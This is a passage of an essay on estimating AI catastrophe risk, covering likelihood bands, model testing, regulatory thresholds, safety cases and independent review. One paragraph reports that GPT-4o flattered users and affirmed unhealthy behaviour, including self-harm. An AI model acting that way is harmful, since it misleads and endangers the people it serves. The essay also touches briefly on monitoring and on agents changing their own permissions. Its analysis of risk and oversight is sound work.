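Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, use bands for a more practical reason. They think exact probabilities for unprecedented events give a false impression of precision, but assessors can often choose the right order of magnitude. Most of their likelihood levels cover a factor of ten. For example, one level runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, which assessors can compare with the chance that a natural pregnancy produces triplets. Assessors also choose one of six severity levels, and a table converts the two choices into a risk level from 0 to 9.

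Bands make it easier to compare AI systems and can save a team from arguing over whether a risk is 2% or 3%. Wisakanto and colleagues also require assessors to write down their evidence and assumptions, which may be more useful than the score. The project's web page, *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, warns that preset categories and examples may anchor assessors and make them overlook unusual scenarios.

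The bands widen quickly when an attack has several steps. If each of four steps has a probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the probability of the whole sequence could be anywhere from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10,000. The severity levels are much wider than the likelihood levels, and a single level includes both $40 billion and $30 trillion in damage.

If assessors still disagree after discussing their reasons, the team keeps the highest well-supported estimate. This guards against complacency, but adding more assessors can then raise a score and never lower it. For each group of related hazards, the report gives the score of the worst scenario instead of adding the scenarios together. That can make the risk look too small, since twenty separate scenarios with a 1 in 20,000 chance each add up to about 1 in 1,000.

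### One safeguard, five answers

The $50 million safeguard shows how much the form of the answer can matter. The evidence is the same in every row of the table except the fourth, where the reviewers are less sure of their two 1% figures. Belief and plausibility treat the 1% chance of a flaw as ignorance, so nobody has to guess how dangerous the system would be if the model were wrong.

| Form of the answer | Estimated risk | Buy the safeguard? | What it hides |
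|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own probability | 1 in a million | No | The chance that the model is wrong |
| Probability corrected for flaws | About 1 in 10,000 | Yes | That 99% of it comes from two rough guesses |
| Belief and plausibility | 1 in a million and 1% | Depends how the company treats ignorance | How likely anything between the two is |
| Set of probabilities | 2 in a million to 1 in 100 | Depends on the decision rule | Which part of the range is more credible |
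| Likelihood band | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Yes | That the estimate is at the very bottom of the band |

The model's own probability is the only one that clearly supports refusing, and it leaves out any chance that the model is wrong. The band gives a clear answer partly by luck. If the reviewers had put the chance of a flaw at 0.9% instead of 1%, the risk would have fallen into the band below, where the expected loss runs from $10 million to $100 million and the right choice is unclear.

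For this decision, the corrected probability is the most useful single figure, but the company should see the range beside it. The range shows that the case for buying depends on two guesses, which reviewers can try to improve. They could ask an independent team to look for flaws in the model, or work out what would happen if its main assumption failed. Belief and plausibility are more useful earlier, when the company is deciding whether it knows enough to estimate the risk.

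None of this would satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor if a government wanted to impose the safeguard on every developer. The public could see where the one-in-ten-thousand estimate came from, but people who rejected either guess would still have no reason to accept it.

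## What decisions can an untested estimate support?

Insurers can check a flood model against records of past floods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the only complete test of a model of an AI catastrophe is the event people want to prevent. If a government requires safeguards because of an estimate and no catastrophe follows, people will still disagree about whether the safeguards worked or the danger never existed.

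A few more years without a catastrophe would do little to test estimates of the risk, so governments and companies have to base some decisions on untested ones. Casper and Mindermann (2026) write in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that early measures against a risk may turn out to be unnecessary or useless, but that people who always wait for clear evidence will neglect some risks until they cause harm. So it matters which decisions would still be right if the estimate were badly wrong.

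### Checking the parts

Analysts can test some of a model's inputs by experiment. Suppose a model of a cyberattack assumes that 30% of novices with AI can break into a certain kind of network, and a trial finds that only 12% can. If the model simply multiplies its inputs, the corrected total will be 60% lower. Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing the trial with the model's estimate before putting the new data into the model. Once analysts have adjusted a model to fit a trial, they can't use the same trial to test it. Uplift trials don't test some inputs, such as how many people want to attack.

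Analysts can also backtest a model by giving it only the information available in, say, 2024 and comparing its output with the losses of 2025. This works best where the records are consistent. If two sources differ threefold on the same year's losses, a model that is wrong by a factor of three can still match one of them exactly. A good match would also mostly be evidence of the model's accuracy on ordinary crime, which causes most recorded losses.

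An analyst can do a sensitivity analysis without any observed outcomes, by varying one input across its plausible range and seeing how much the result changes. If the result hardly changes, an error in that input matters little. If a small change in the input reverses the conclusion, the analyst should either find better evidence for that input or drop the conclusion.

Changing inputs one at a time can miss the effect of correlated errors. A model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten inputs has 45. Jackson and colleagues also suggest checking whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the numbers. A stable order shows that the model is coherent, but it could still be wrong. Sensitivity analysis also can't show the importance of a factor the analyst left out.

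### Two models and three safeguards

Suppose two teams estimate the yearly losses from AI-assisted attacks on a country's power companies. Both divide the losses into those caused by stolen staff passwords and those caused by exploited software flaws. They consider three measures. Stricter login checks would prevent 80% of the password losses, faster software repairs would prevent half of the losses from flaws, and better backups would prevent 30% of all losses.

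| $ million a year | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Losses from stolen passwords | 60 | 5 |
| Losses from software flaws | 40 | 3 |
| Total losses | 100 | 8 |
| Saved by login checks | 48 | 4.0 |
| Saved by backups | 30 | 2.4 |
| Saved by faster repairs | 20 | 1.5 |

Team A's total is more than 12 times Team B's, but both rank the safeguards in the same order. In a sensitivity analysis, login checks save the most as long as stolen passwords cause more than about 38% of the losses, and both teams put that share at 60% or slightly higher. The number of attackers might be the most uncertain input, but it doesn't affect the ranking if more attackers would raise both kinds of loss equally.

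Jackson and colleagues think this kind of agreement may matter more for decisions than getting the total right. That seems correct for deciding which safeguard to buy first, but not for deciding whether to buy any. If login checks cost $10 million a year, they are worth buying by Team A's estimate and a waste of money by Team B's. A regulator who allowed expected losses of up to $20 million would also reach opposite conclusions depending on which team she believed.

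The agreement may also be weaker evidence than it looks. If both teams had used a single chain of multiplied steps, halving any step would have halved the total in both models, so they could hardly have ranked the safeguards differently. In the example, both teams assume that login checks prevent 80% of password losses. If they got that figure from a company that sells login checks, the second model adds little evidence to the first.

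Weather forecasters average several models, giving more weight to those with better records. Jackson and colleagues suggest something similar for AI. Forecasters can compare each day's prediction with the next day's weather, but nobody has such scores for AI catastrophes, so the weights would be another matter of judgement. For now, finding out why the models disagree seems more useful. If the two teams differ mainly over how many groups would attack a power company, more research on that number would help more than averaging $100 million and $8 million.

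### Why an incomplete model gives a lower bound

Suppose a model covers five routes by which AI could cause a catastrophe, with a combined probability of 0.4% a year. Any route the analysts missed can only add to the total. The true figure is 0.8% if the five routes make up half of the real risk, and 4% if they make up a tenth. Jackson and colleagues report that many current methods may therefore give only a lower bound, and that nobody has an objective way to decide when a set of scenarios is complete enough.

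The combined estimate for the five routes is a lower bound on the total risk only if the individual estimates are about right. If experts have overestimated all of them tenfold, the true total could be below 0.4% even with the missing routes included. Analysts who want to claim a lower bound therefore need to use low estimates for the routes they cover.

Tests of AI systems have the same limitation. Casper and Mindermann explain that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a system could do. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's tests didn't reveal how strongly GPT-4o would flatter its users, and the model affirmed unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm, in some of them. Testers can raise the lower bound by giving a model more tools or by testing a version that never refuses requests, but this still doesn't give them an upper bound.

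A risk model that leaves out some scenarios can justify restricting an AI system, but it can't by itself justify releasing one, because the missing scenarios can only add to the risk. Suppose a regulator will not allow a system with a catastrophe risk above 1% a year. If a sound lower bound is 2%, she can refuse permission without knowing about the missing scenarios. If the lower bound is 0.4%, she can't conclude that the system is safe, because the missing scenarios could bring the total above 1%.

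Incomplete models are more useful for ranking safeguards, but those rankings can be misleading too. The two teams' models of the power companies leave out employees who help the attackers, so a safeguard against disloyal staff would show no benefit in either model, however valuable it was.

### What the rules require

In the European Union, developers of the most advanced models can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. According to Future of Life Institute's unofficial guide, *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories commit to modelling how the harm from each systemic risk could happen, estimating the risk, and using their own acceptance criteria to decide whether to go ahead. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) states that developers will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced method can conclusively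 rule out the risk.

No one can conclusively rule out a risk with an incomplete and untested model, so the exception should rarely apply to the catastrophes considered here. But experts disagree about what the state of the art is, and the form of the estimate isn't fixed either. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* gives examples of acceptable estimates that range from a single word such as "moderate" to a range of probabilities paired with a range of damage in euros. Two developers could therefore follow the same code and accept very different levels of risk.

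California's Senate Bill 53 sets a numerical threshold for the size of the harm but no minimum probability. The law covers a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to harm on that scale, and reasonable people could disagree about whether a 1 in 100,000 chance is material.

Older industries have limits on likelihood too.

| Rule | Harm | Limit on likelihood | Who sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
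| EU code of practice | Systemic risks | None in the code | Each developer |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage | None | Not applicable |
| American aviation | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight hour | The regulator |
| British nuclear power | Death | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million | The regulator |

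A limit on AI catastrophes that affect a whole society would have to apply to all copies of a system together, and probably to all developers together. Aviation's limit of one catastrophe per billion hours makes sense when each failure affects one aircraft. But one million copies of an AI system running all year would add up to about 8.8 billion hours of use, so the same limit would permit almost nine catastrophes a year.

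Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probability estimates with fixed guarantees against unacceptable events. One common safety goal is that no single failure may cause loss of life. An engineer can check a design against that goal without estimating how often each part fails.

Developers can't yet offer such guarantees about an AI model itself, because they don't understand its internal logic well enough. Touzet and colleagues want more research into provably safe systems. In the meantime, companies could apply fixed rules to what surrounds the model, such as ensuring that no agent can change its own permissions. That rule would be worth having whether the risk was 1% or 0.01%.

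### How developers report risk

AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise to add safeguards or withhold a model. Jackson and colleagues compared the cyberattack thresholds that companies had published by January 2026. They found few probabilities and many words such as "meaningful", "material" and "significant", usually without definitions.

A few thresholds did contain numbers. Meta's threshold refers to software flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find. xAI defines a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An early version of OpenAI's framework treated a model as high-risk if it more than doubled the speed at which people did key hacking tasks, but OpenAI later removed that figure, and Jackson and colleagues don't know why. These numbers describe a system's abilities or the size of a harm, not the probability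 of a catastrophe.

The ratings that Anthropic gave Mythos 5 and OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra later in 2026 also describe what a model can do, not how likely a catastrophe is.

Many companies also ask only how much a new model adds to the risk from existing ones. This is a fair question if the existing models are freely available, since withholding the new one then achieves little. But suppose each release increases the risk by 20%, and nobody considers that "significant". After ten releases the risk is about six times as high, and no company has crossed a threshold. A fixed baseline, such as what attackers could do without AI, would prevent this, although it gets harder to measure every year.

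Some developers have also begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. For example, a developer might argue that an agent working inside a bank lacks the skill to cause a major cyberattack, and that monitoring would stop it in time if it tried. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have used safety cases for particular risks, while some researchers want developers to use them to show that the probability of a catastrophe is below an agreed limit.

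Touzet and colleagues object to replacing risk models with safety cases, because the people who write safety cases don't try to cover every scenario or estimate how likely each one is. They would rather use a risk model's results as evidence in a safety case. More fundamentally, critics argue that safety cases suit mature technologies and may give false reassurance when the risks are numerous and hard to define. A safety case is still more useful than a rating alone, because the developer has to state claims that a reviewer can challenge. If the reviewer shows that the bank's monitoring misses half of all attempts, everyone can see which part of the argument has failed.

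### Should thresholds be numerical?

Jackson and colleagues want numerical thresholds mainly because people can tell when they are approaching one. A company can also quietly change what it means by "significant", but a change from 0.1% to 1% is hard to hide. With a number, a regulator can compare AI with other dangers and ask how much a safeguard would lower the risk.

One objection is false precision. A figure of 0.09% looks measured, even if it came from a few experts and a chain of guesses. Some harms, such as human rights violations, are also hard to express as a probability and a cost, so officials might neglect them in favour of risks that are easier to count.

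The incentives may be a bigger problem. Casper and Mindermann note that risk assessments can determine whether a company may deploy a system that cost billions of dollars. Suppose the risk limit is 0.1% a year and the evidence is compatible with anything from 0.05% to 2%. The developer has a strong incentive to choose assumptions that lead to 0.09%, and no future event is likely to prove that estimate wrong. NASA's managers had similar reasons to believe that the chance of losing a Shuttle was 1 in 100,000.

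A regulator could apply the limit to the top of the range instead of the best guess. The developer would then fail, because the top of its range, 2%, is far above the 0.1% limit. Companies that sign the EU code already have to include a safety margin for uncertainty, though *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers often leave it out. But with ranges this wide, a strict margin would block almost every advanced system, including some safe ones, and would give developers an incentive to report narrow ranges instead of low guesses.

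Setting a separate limit for each risk can also allow too much total risk. If a developer reports a 0.08% risk for each of four different catastrophes, each is below a 0.1% limit, but the combined risk is about 0.32%. Few developers explain how they would judge the total.

Verbal thresholds don't remove these problems. A developer that wants to release a model can argue about the word "meaningful" as easily as it can adjust a probability, and outsiders will find the argument harder to check. The case for numbers is therefore strongest when crossing the limit leads to an investigation, more testing or a temporary restriction. If the estimate is too high, the developer loses some time and money. Using a low number as permission to release a system is much riskier, because the mistake might be irreversible.

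### Revision and independent review

A risk model can go out of date within months. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought analysts should revise a model when the evidence changes, for example after the release of a much more capable AI system, a new kind of attack or a surprising test result. A fixed schedule alone would be too slow when AI is changing quickly and wasteful when it isn't. The EU code combines the two approaches. According to *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, developers should reassess at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to doubt that their measures are adequate.

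Analysts need a list of the model's assumptions, with the evidence for each and how confident they are in it, so they can notice when a revision is due. One assumption might be that AI can't yet help much with sophisticated attacks on power companies. When a new system passes a relevant test, analysts can look up which estimates relied on that assumption and revise those instead of rebuilding the whole model.

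The threshold should be harder to change than the estimate. Casper and Mindermann report that some companies have revised their safety frameworks when a system crossed an earlier threshold. There can be good reasons for this, since a threshold written years in advance may turn out to measure the wrong thing. But a company that can move its own limit after crossing it isn't bound by it. Aircraft manufacturers can't do this because the regulator sets the limit.

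Developers are the obvious choice to build the first version of a risk model, because they know their systems best and have records of how people use them. Outsiders should then be able to challenge the model with their own evidence. Jackson and colleagues add that an organisation that helps a developer with its model should not later audit that model.

Independent review is difficult to arrange when the developer pays for it. In many reviews that companies call external, the developer chooses the reviewers, decides what they examine and may be able to block publication of bad results. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites proposals to pay reviewers from a common fund, have regulators rotate them among companies, and give them a legal right to publish serious findings. Reviewers also need access to more than a model's answers, because tests that look only at answers tend to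 miss risks. Developers worry that deeper access would expose their systems to theft.

Publishing everything could help attackers, since a detailed model of a biological attack partly explains how to carry one out. Jackson and colleagues describe a compromise: publish the general findings, but share the detailed scenarios and numbers only with trusted technical bodies. They also report support for legally protecting people who disclose a risk in good faith, because a developer that fears a lawsuit may not write the risk down.

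Some participants suggested that a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews research from many independent groups, could compare different teams' models. The IPCC works by consensus, which has left it open to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates, and its reports have tended to understate how fast the climate would change. An AI panel would face similar pressure from governments, and also from companies whose products depend on the result. It could limit the effect of this pressure by publishing each team's estimate beside the agreed one, so that readers could still see a high estimate that the panel rejected.
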